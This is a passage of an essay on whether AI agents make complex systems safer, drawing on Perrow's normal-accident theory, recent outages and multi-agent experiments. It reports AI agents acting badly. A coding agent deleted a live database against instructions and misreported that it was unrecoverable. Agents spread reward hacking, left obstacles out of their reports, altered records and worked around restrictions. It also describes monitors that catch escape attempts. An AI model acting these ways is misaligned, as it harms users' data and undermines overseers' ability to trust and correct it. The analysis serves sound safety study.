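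The objection is largely right for a system that stays as it is. Models' skill is also improving quickly. In tests by Fu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of the time and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54%. Letting a model think for longer helped much less. Across eight models, moving from the lowest effort setting to the highest raised the pass rate from 39.2% to 43.8% and multiplied the cost by 2.3.

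Even a perfect reasoner cannot tell two causes apart if they produce identical readings. In the three applications that Tian and colleagues used, 39%, 47% and 76% of alerts were consistent with more than one of the faults active at the time. In such cases the operator has to run tests, which take time. With three equally likely causes and four minutes to test each, it may need two tests, or eight minutes, to be sure. That is too long if the system has only six minutes of slack, so slack is useful however capable the operator is. Better instruments would help, and an AI could read far more of them than a person could. But Cook points out that the hidden flaws in a complex system keep changing, partly because of the work people do to remove them, so instruments that would have caught the last accident may miss the next one.

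Some things are also unpredictable for everybody, which Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible error. They doubt, for example, that AI will forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people. In a payment service, a good enough investigator could find the cause of a broken server, but nobody can know exactly how many people will shop in the next ten minutes.

Other agents add a different difficulty because they react. Suppose that ten payment companies use the same model and that one of the networks connecting them to banks slows down. Each company's agent moves its traffic to a second network, which has room for the traffic of only three companies. Each move would have been right if only one agent had made it, but together they overload the second network. The selling algorithm of 2010 was in a similar loop, because its own sales helped raise the trading volume that set its pace.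 A very capable agent might work out that its copies would reason the same way, and move only a random 30% of its traffic. That would solve the problem if the others did the same, but an agent built by a rival, or an attacker who had learned the rule, might not.

The system also includes its operator and the owners who decide what the operator should run. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) restates Perrow's point that designers would probably have removed any failure they foresaw, so the failures that remain are the ones nobody foresaw. A superhuman designer would leave fewer. But *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, sets out two of Woods's assumptions that would constrain any operator: resources are always finite, and change never stops. An operator with limited time must choose which signals to examine, and what it learned about the system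 last month may no longer be true. If the law of stretched systems holds, owners will also respond to a better operator by building something larger and faster, until even that operator can only just cope.

Perrow's theory survives the objection in a narrower form. It no longer implies that a given plant must have normal accidents whoever runs it, but only that owners who keep enlarging their systems to the limit of their operators' understanding will go on having them. This depends on the owners' choices as much as on the technology. The narrower theory could also turn out to be false. The objection would be right if companies used better agents for ten years to run systems of about the same size, with the same slack, and serious multi-fault accidents became much rarer.

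An AI operator also needs servers, networks and login systems, and in computing these may be the same systems it manages. An agent that runs on a server can't repair that server once it has failed. The payment company could host its agents with a separate provider, so that the service and its operator are less likely to fail together, but the agents would still need a working connection to the machines they repair. If that connection failed, the repairs would fall to engineers who now see five faults a year, in a system its owners had designed for a faster operator.

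## What outages and agent experiments show about coupling

On the night of 19 October 2025, automatic software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and databases to other companies, broke part of the system it managed and could not repair it. The fault was in DNS, the internet's address book, which programs use to find Amazon's DynamoDB database. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new list of addresses, and another, the Enactor, put the latest list into effect. Amazon ran three copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres so that the others could carry on if one failed.

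Amazon described the sequence in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). While one Enactor was running unusually slowly, a second put a newer list in place and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer list with its old one. It had checked at the start that its list was the newest, but the check was out of date by then. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old list, which left the entry for DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia empty. The empty entry also stopped all three Enactors from making further updates.

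These programs followed fixed rules, so AI played no part. One copy ran late but nothing else had failed, so the outage closely fits Perrow's idea of an unexpected interaction. Redundancy contributed to the outage, because a single Enactor could not have overwritten its own newer work in this way.

There was almost no slack, and programs failed as soon as they tried to open a new connection. Engineers found the fault after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours. By then the fault had affected the system that places customers' virtual machines on physical servers. That system depended on DynamoDB to keep its claims on those servers current, and many claims had lapsed. When it tried to renew them all at once, renewals expired before it could finish. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They cut the incoming work and restarted some machines. Later,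 automatic health checks kept taking sound equipment out of service, and engineers switched that automation off too. Virtual machines were back to normal about 14 hours after the start, more than 11 hours after engineers repaired the original fault.

Faster diagnosis might have shortened the outage by much more than the time saved on diagnosis. The claims lapsed gradually, so an AI agent that found the empty address in five minutes instead of 50 would have left fewer to renew. This supports the case for AI management, although the engineers regained control by slowing automation down or turning it off.

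### A fast channel for a learning filter

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. A file lists the features of a request that the model uses. Bots change their behaviour quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

On 18 November 2025, a change to a Cloudflare database made a query return duplicate rows, according to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* by Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive. The query built a file that normally held about 60 features, and the software that read the file had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to many websites got error pages.

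The engineers first suspected an attack. They were rolling out the database change gradually, so the query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on, and websites recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence. The main outage lasted about three hours, until engineers stopped sending new files, put an old one back and restarted the software.

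The channel that spread the bad file existed to supply the model with data, though the model did not misjudge anything and so AI was not the cause in the ordinary sense. A filter that has to keep up with attackers needs fresh data everywhere within minutes, and a channel that fast spreads a bad file just as quickly. Other systems that learn from recent data will face the same trade-off between updating quickly and limiting the spread of errors. Cloudflare could have kept most of the speed by having each server check the file and fall back on the previous one if it looked wrong.

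Cloudflare was also running an older version of the software for some customers. Their websites stayed up, but this version scored every visitor as definitely a bot, so sites that blocked bots turned real people away. The two versions failed differently, which limited the outage, as Maas had argued varied designs would do.

### Many cars and one help desk

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the road, some at junctions, and added to traffic jams.

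Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but sometimes asked staff to confirm their choice. Waymo had set up these checks as a precaution when the service was small. The blackout caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

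Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, a car gets an answer almost at once. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes. Requiring a person's approval loosens the coupling between a car's mistake and its effect on the street, but it also couples the cars to each other because they all depend on the same few people. The system works when cars ask for help independently, but a blackout causes many of them to ask at the same time.

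AI was a cause here, along with the power cut and the approval rule. Stopping was safe for each car, but it is not safe for a city when hundreds of cars stop at once. Waymo regained control by suspending the service and telling the cars to pull over or return to their depots in waves. It then decided to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. Those confirmations were a bottleneck but also a check, so reducing them is an improvement only if the cars can handle dark junctions safely without them.

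### Agents that deleted live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. After he told the agent to make no more changes, it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin recovered it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

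The second case is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and customers lost a cost-tracking service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that an engineer's access permissions had been too broad, that any tool could have done the same, and that the outage affected one service in part of China. It nonetheless began requiring a second reviewer for access to live systems.

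Amazon's defence and the newspaper's account are compatible. An agent took a drastic step, and nothing stopped it. By Perrow's definitions, the Amazon and Lemkin incidents are both component failure accidents, because any engineer who knew what access the agents had could have predicted how one bad command would cause the damage. Neither had any slack between the command and the loss, though in Lemkin's case a backup made the loss reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit an agent's access and keep its actions reversible would probably have prevented most of the harm in both.

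### The outages of November 2026

In the week beginning 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed, the US government stopped flights across the country, and several banks, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages. Many people suspected that AI, or an attacker using it, was responsible. Officials explained the flight stoppage in more detail than the other failures.

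At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, gives the FAA's figures. Devices on the network were making roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilized the ageing equipment. The national ground stop lasted until 8:15 p.m. and was the longest since the attacks of September 2001. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautioned that the stoppage did not directly cause all of them. The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack.

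On 1 December, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress how the November national ground stop began. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician tried again on 13 November, but the main fibre-optic line had an unnoticed fault and the router did not configure properly. The technician forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line". ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes this as a preliminary root cause.

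The companies involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre made worse. According to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026), Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new device, replied that the device had performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail". Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a configuration error and poor monitoring. He told senators that L3Harris had not watched the network well enough during the upgrade and that the FAA also needed to improve its own monitoring.

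All of the accounts describe a flood of messages, and none mentions AI as a cause. The unnoticed fault, the forced installation, the old equipment and the backup line, which helped spread the trouble, fit Perrow's theory well. But the organization also had warnings. The first installation had failed three weeks earlier. In 2009 an FAA outage had delayed 820 flights, and an inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris.

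The network was tightly coupled, but the air traffic had slack. Aircraft on the ground could wait, and *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) cites reports that about 3,500 already in the air landed safely. Stopping departures is the kind of safe stop that Leveson and colleagues looked for, but it disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026). People regained control by finding and blocking the two sites that the flood seemed to come from, in El Dorado and in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA then switched off the relevant function on more than 60 similar routers.

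Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the company's 12 November failure to a hidden Windows defect that made the servers connecting users to their email unresponsive under heavy load. That day, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had shifted onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers these three conditions normal, even in combination. When capacity fell, the service automatically redistributed the traffic, and Microsoft called what followed a "cascading failure" (quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, 2026). Such redistribution can raise r, the average number of further failures that each failure causes.

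Microsoft lists Copilot, its AI assistant, among the services the outage affected, so a company that relied on Copilot to help it work without email could have lost both at once.

### Did AI-driven patching cause the rest?

The leading explanation for the other outages is that AI now finds security flaws faster than firms can fix them safely. Firms used to test patches, the software changes that fix these flaws, for some time and install them on quiet weekend nights. In *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, Barmann (2026) reports Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's view that AI tools find flaws at "breakneck" speed and that fear of attack forces the company to deploy fixes at once, without the more careful testing it used to do. Other firms now patch in the middle of the week, when a mistake affects more people.

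The accounts of each outage differ a great deal in quality:

| Outage | Cause given | Who gave it | Was AI-driven patching to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Router installation that flooded a network | FAA and L3Harris | No |
| Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect under heavy load | Microsoft | Not by Microsoft's account |
| Bank of America | Rapid security patching | Its chief executive | Yes |
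| JPMorgan Chase | Disputed | A senator's office, against the bank's own account | Unproven |
| NSA internal network | Disputed | A senator's office, against the agency's own account | Unproven |
| Apple, United Airlines | Patching | Commentators | Unproven |

The best evidence that patching caused the outages comes from Bank of America. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time patching against AI threats for recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). The bank had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks.

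The rest of the evidence is weaker than some headlines suggested. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages* (Tangermann, 2026) relies on the *Washington Sun*, which quoted people who had spoken to Congress. *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (Crosscheck, 2026) points out that three of those people were anonymous. Crosscheck, a small fact-checking site, rated the claim misleading because it contradicted the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. It published that verdict on 18 November, six days before Moynihan's statement appeared, so the verdict now looks too sceptical about at least one bank. But a chief executive has some reason to blame an outage on efforts to protect customers from hackers rather than on poor software testing.

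The mechanism itself is sound, and a hypothetical example illustrates how strong it could be. Suppose that 1% of a firm's patches break something, that a week of testing catches nine in ten of those, and that the firm installs 100 patches a month. About one harmful patch a year gets through. If AI then finds ten times as many flaws, the firm has 1,000 patches a month to install. If it also cuts testing to a day, which catches only half of the harmful patches, 60 a year get through, about 50 times as many. The larger volume accounts for a factor of ten and the shorter testing for a factor of five.

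Here attackers take away a firm's slack, because a firm that tests a patch for a week leaves the flaw open for a week, whereas in the law of stretched systems owners choose to use up their slack. Firms can still get some of the protection of a long test in a few hours by installing the patch on a few machines first and keeping a quick way to undo it. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If he is right, it would help if the AI that finds a flaw also traced what depends on the faulty code.

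Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the problem to peak and then fade as firms work through old flaws. That is plausible for old code, but firms are writing new code much faster than before.

Nobody has settled whether the week's outages had anything in common. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, see a mixture of routine upgrades, rushed patches and attacks. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, quotes the columnist John Herrman's view that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". Whether that is likely depends on how often such outages happen. If large, unrelated outages happened once a week on average, a week with five or more would occur in about one year in six. If they happened once a fortnight, such a week would occur about once a century. No official body publishes a count of these outages, and reporters who are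 looking for them will find more.

A cluster of outages can also have a common cause that nobody planned. Broniatowski (2026), in *When Everything Breaks, Who Is in Control?*, argues that the parts of a system with no central controller can behave as if coordinated, because they respond to each other and to the same changes. If one new model exposes flaws at many banks, the banks will all rush to patch in the same weeks. The resulting outages would be separate but share a cause, as when backup parts fail together in a common-mode failure.

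### Errors and cheating among agents

Outage reports seldom show how likely one failure is to cause another. Experiments on groups of agents can measure this, because researchers can plant an error and count the failures that follow.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of arranging several agents. They ran 180 combinations of arrangement, model and task, using models from three families and tasks that included financial analysis, web research and planning. They also estimated how much each arrangement multiplied errors relative to one agent working alone:

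| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, and agents that also talk to each other | 5.1 |
| Decentralized | Agents talk to each other with no coordinator | 7.8 |
| Independent | Agents work separately and a program combines the results | 17.2 |

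The largest factor, 17.2, is for agents that never communicate, so it measures the effect of combining unchecked work, not errors spreading from one agent to another. It is also hard to interpret as a ratio of task failure rates. A system cannot fail more than 100% of the time, so the single agent would have to fail less than 6% of the time, and the tasks were too hard for that. The ranking of the arrangements is therefore more useful than the numbers.

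That order favours central checking, which fits Perrow's view that tight coupling needs central command. But every other agent depends on a central coordinator, so the whole group follows its mistakes. Centralized groups did about 81% better than a single agent on the financial tasks, which split easily into separate pieces, but every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks, where each step depended on the last and left no room for added coordination.

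*From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies how errors spread by treating a group of agents as a network in which each message can pass on an error. It proposes an early test of whether an error is likely to grow, which plays the same part as r in the cascade formula. In experiments on six commonly used agent frameworks, one planted falsehood could lead to widespread failure. How far it spread depended on the shape of the network, and once the agents had agreed on something false, they were slow to give it up. A program that traced each claim back to its origin raised the share of planted errors that the group resisted from 32% to more than 89%. The program checked messages without changing who talked to whom, which suggests that owners can loosen the coupling in such systems with little change. However, the researchers chose the errors, and real ones may be harder to recognize.

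Agents can also spread cheating to one another, where cheating means passing a task's test without doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this behavior with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans beforehand, which makes it harder to select only flattering results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent the spread, and agents continued to cheat on new tasks.

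In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. These figures allow a rough estimate of r, the average number of further cheats each cheat causes. If the neighbour's influence explains the whole 42-point difference and each agent's work reaches two others, r is about 0.84, and the total stops at about six. If it reaches three others, r is about 1.26, and cheating spreads until there are no more agents to influence. One neighbour's influence could be smaller, because some agents may have had several cheating neighbours. But the calculation suggests that an owner could prevent a runaway spread just by limiting how many agents see each other's work.

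This is the most worrying of the three studies for AI-managed systems. In the payment service, an agent might cheat by changing an alert's threshold to clear the alert, and other agents would learn that this closes a case. This resembles what Snook called practical drift, in which everyday practice moves away from the written rules, but a human organization usually takes years to drift.

### Where automation has made things safer

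The best data on accident rates for any system that AI runs come from driverless cars. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo had nine property damage claims, compared with an expected 78, and two injury claims, compared with an expected 26. Two is a small number, but even if Waymo was very lucky and the true average was seven, its cars would still have had about 73% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

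Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, reached similar results over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries, than human drivers would have had. Waymo's involvement is a reason for caution, though insurance claims are hard to hide because the other party usually files them.

Deaths are too rare to compare over such distances. American drivers have about one or two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers.

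These rates cover ordinary crashes, which Perrow would mostly call component failure accidents, and the AI driver is much better at avoiding them. The San Francisco blackout hardly affects the figures, because a car stuck at a junction has not crashed. A fleet can therefore have an excellent record per mile and still be exposed to a single event that stops every car at once. The record shows how good each driver is but doesn't measure how much the drivers have in common.

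Evidence on repair times from electricity networks predates the current generation of AI. Some utilities have switches that find a damaged section of line, cut it off and restore power to everyone else by another route. The US Department of Energy (2014) studied 266 such operations at five utilities over a year. The switches reduced the number of customers who lost power by up to 45% and the total time customers spent without it by up to 51%, though the typical gain was smaller. Utilities that let the switches act alone generally saved more time than those that had an operator confirm each step.

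The switches loosen the coupling in the most direct way, by cutting the link between a damaged part and its neighbours. Their task is simple because a broken line is a familiar fault and isolating it usually leaves the rest of the network safe. AWS's health checks isolated equipment in a similar way in October 2025, but they removed equipment that was working.

Most published gains from AI agents in computing are faster first diagnoses, as in the results from Anthropic and Amazon. Nobody has published a company's rate of serious outages before and after agents took over, with the size of its systems held constant.

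### What nobody counts

The few outages described here are known because they were large. Companies do not publish the faults that their software contained in time, just as the Navy kept no record of wrong engine settings that a sailor had corrected. Without a count of contained faults, AWS's outage could be one failure among a thousand successes or one among ten. News about agents has the same bias, because it covers the databases they delete but not the disasters they prevent.

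Most of the accounts also come from the companies whose systems failed. AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft published useful technical detail, but each decided what to leave out, and Amazon and the *Financial Times* still disagree about whether an AI tool caused the outage in China. The flight stoppage is better documented because the FAA, its contractor and the router's maker had reasons to contradict one another. They dispute who was at fault, so the points they agree on are fairly reliable.

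A useful measure would be the share of faults that spread to a second service. Suppose one fault in 1,000 spreads when engineers are in charge, and agents cut that by half. A company with 10,000 faults in each period would see about ten spread before the change and five after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 faults, it would see a drop from about 100 to 50, which would be hard to explain by chance. The payment service has only 100 faults a year, too few to ever show the difference. Microsoft probably has enough data, since its agent has handled more than 1.5 million incidents, but it has not published how many of them spread.

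## Can AI systems do what reliable organizations do?

Research on high-reliability organizations assumed that people did the noticing, doubting and deciding. F-Secure, a Finnish company that protects computers against malware (viruses and other hostile programs), gave much of this work to software. *High Reliability in Digital Organizing* (Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen, 2019) examines how the company could be both fast and careful, given that people are too slow to inspect every threat and automatic processing makes errors of its own.

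### What F-Secure left to its people

The same researchers had described the company's daily work in *Flexibility vs. Structure*, a 2015 paper based on ten staff interviews. Hundreds of thousands of suspicious files arrived each day from customers' computers. A decade earlier, people had handled most such files. By 2015, a rule engine, a program that applies conditions written by the company's experts, processed every file first and sent a small share to a team in Kuala Lumpur. That team referred hard cases to its senior experts, who referred the hardest to Helsinki.

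The experts assumed that their system was always failing somewhere. They were usually improving its detection of one to ten malware families at a time. Until they finished, they had to choose between blocking some safe files and letting some dangerous ones through. Once an expert understood a new family, they typically wrote a rule, tested it and put it into use within a few hours.

Salovaara and colleagues attribute the need for people to the "frame problem", an algorithm's inability to adapt to situations its developers did not anticipate. A rule that looks for one kind of disguise will miss a virus that uses another. F-Secure surrounded the automatic work, which the researchers call mindless, with people who watched for cases the developers had not anticipated. The evidence comes from one company's staff and includes no count of the threats they missed, so it is stronger evidence of how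 the arrangement worked than of how effective it was.

Language models reduce the frame problem. A rule engine can't handle a file that no rule describes, but an agent can read an unfamiliar log entry and report that it is unfamiliar. Designers still choose what the agent reads, what it may change and what counts as finished. If the payment agent sees only server logs, it can't notice that customers are paying twice, because every server records a success. An agent that is unsure also has to hand the case over, and at F-Secure the workflow did that.

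The 2015 paper also suggests tracking the share of decisions that people make. Small, steady changes by people are a sign of health, while frequent large ones suggest that the automatic part no longer fits its surroundings. In the payment service, engineers handle five faults in 100. A rise to 20 would be a warning, and so would a fall to zero, since the agents might have stopped asking engineers for help.

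### Treating small failures as warnings

Weick and colleagues found five processes in reliable organizations. The first, preoccupation with failure, requires people to notice lapses and report them. AI has advantages here. The Navy never counted the wrong engine settings that sailors corrected in time, but an agent can leave a record of every step, and other software can search all the records.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company ran automated monitors over records of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The monitors found errors in how staff had set up some test environments. Models had made use of those errors, but without compromising any outside system. These were near misses, and a human crew would have had trouble reading that many records.

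The search works only if the records are accurate and complete. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding tool greatly reduced these omissions. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records or hid a change to a program.

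An AI agent that leaves a problem out of its report does the same damage as a sailor who doesn't report a lost tool. Suppose a payment agent has to compare yesterday's refunds with the bank's list, finds the list missing, and reports that the refunds look correct. Nobody learns that the check didn't happen. The number of reported problems falls, and the service appears to be getting safer. Hospital managers face the same ambiguity when a nursing unit reports few errors, but an owner of AI agents can resolve it more easily by planting 100 known obstacles in routine work and counting how many the agents mention.

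Reliable organizations also expect people to stop when something is wrong. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. These cases show that owners cannot rely on a restriction to make an agent stop and ask. They do not show how often models stop when they should, because the report would not include cases where a model stopped.

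An outside control can supply part of what the agent lacks. Anthropic now runs a program that watches for a model trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a test is nearly always safe. The owner of a payment service would need a way to undo unfinished changes before copying this, because stopping a repair halfway through may not be safe.

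### A second opinion from a similar model

Reluctance to simplify depends on people with different concerns challenging each other's explanations, as officers from separate units did on aircraft carriers. AI could do this on a much larger scale, by giving one fault to a dozen agents that can keep debating it without fatigue, or to several different models, as Dietterich recommended.

The boldest claim for this approach is in *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the company Lyzr. Their system breaks a task into small steps, has several models attempt each step, and accepts the majority's answer. If the vote is close, it adds voters, up to 13. Using models that each err on 5% of steps, the researchers report 3.4 errors per million steps, which matches the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing.

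The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent. A majority vote of five is wrong only when at least three voters are wrong, which happens on 0.116% of steps. With 13 voters, the figure falls to about one in a million. But different models' errors are seldom independent, and three recent measurements show how much they overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. The 60% does not measure how often both models are wrong, so it is not enough on its own to work out how often a second checker would miss a mistake.

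That calculation also needs the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if one model's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if the two always fail together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

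Suppose two agents in the payment service each choose one of four possible diagnoses, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, they would agree on the same wrong diagnosis about eight times in 10,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39 and they had a 60% chance of making the same wrong choice when both were wrong, they would do so about 126 times. The correlation and the 60% come from different tests, so 126 is a rough illustration. But a company that expected eight would let through about 15 times as many agreed mistakes.

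Kohli also converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. With *n* voters and an average correlation of ρ, a panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Nine voters at 0.39 are worth about 2.2, and no number of further voters would bring the total above 2.6. Human annotators were not fully independent either, but their panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of question.

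Stronger models still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three leading models from different companies which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The overlap on this test hardly changed after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty, which suggests that it was not mainly due to accurate models failing only on the hardest questions.

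Patel and colleagues did measure a correlation, of about 0.08 between models from different families, and they provide a formula for its effect. The formula treats the correlation ρ as the chance that all the voters fail or succeed together, so that the panel's error rate is at most

(1 − ρ) × (the rate if errors were independent) + ρ × (one model's error rate).

For 13 voters that each err 5% of the time, it gives these results:

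| Correlation between errors | Where the figure comes from | Panel's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed independence | about 0.0001% |
| 0.08 | Patel and colleagues | 0.4% |
| 0.39 | Kohli | 2.0% |
| 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues | 2.8% |

At the Lyzr team's correlation, the limit is about 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the advertised rate. They also calculated that a panel of 11 could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the standard, but they made an algebra error. By their formula, 11 voters miss the standard even with no correlation, and 13 can tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005. Voting still helps, since 0.4% is much better than 5%, but it won't reduce errors to a few per million.

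Which models vote also matters. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and weaker, openly available ones. Adding five of the weaker models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, up from 1.9. But a vote among just the three leading models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the larger panel, because the weaker models also added mistakes.

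A vote can also discard the right answer when one of the models has it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

For the payment service, a short, fixed program that compares the number of charges with the number of orders would probably be a better second checker than another language model. It would catch double charging however persuasive the agents' diagnosis was. It would make mistakes too, but there is no reason to expect the same ones the agents make.

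### Who tests the whole system

Sensitivity to operations, or keeping a current picture of the whole system, is the one process that Salovaara and colleagues did not find at F-Secure. It ought to be an AI's strongest process, since an AI can read every instrument at once. But the company had handed the minute-by-minute work to software, and its people studied cases afterwards. Nobody needed to watch the whole system as it ran, and people lost sight of its details.

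The same gap can appear within a team of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not communicate with each other. The job they studied most was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

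The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget would pay to treat only 14, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers measured how many cases each program caught.

The teams' programs caught far fewer than the single agents' did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two less capable models.

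Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each assume that somebody else will help. Coding agents kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, or to fix the problem once they found it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, 84% of the gap disappeared. They used another AI model to identify the behaviours in the agents' records, and that model had access to each program's performance, which could have biased its judgements.

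They then tried various ways of reorganizing the team:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
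| Team with both the lead and the specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the finished program and authorized to change any file in it. The manager wrote the safety specification before dividing up the work. The specification hardly affected how often agents tested the program, and seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the only arrangement that reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant.

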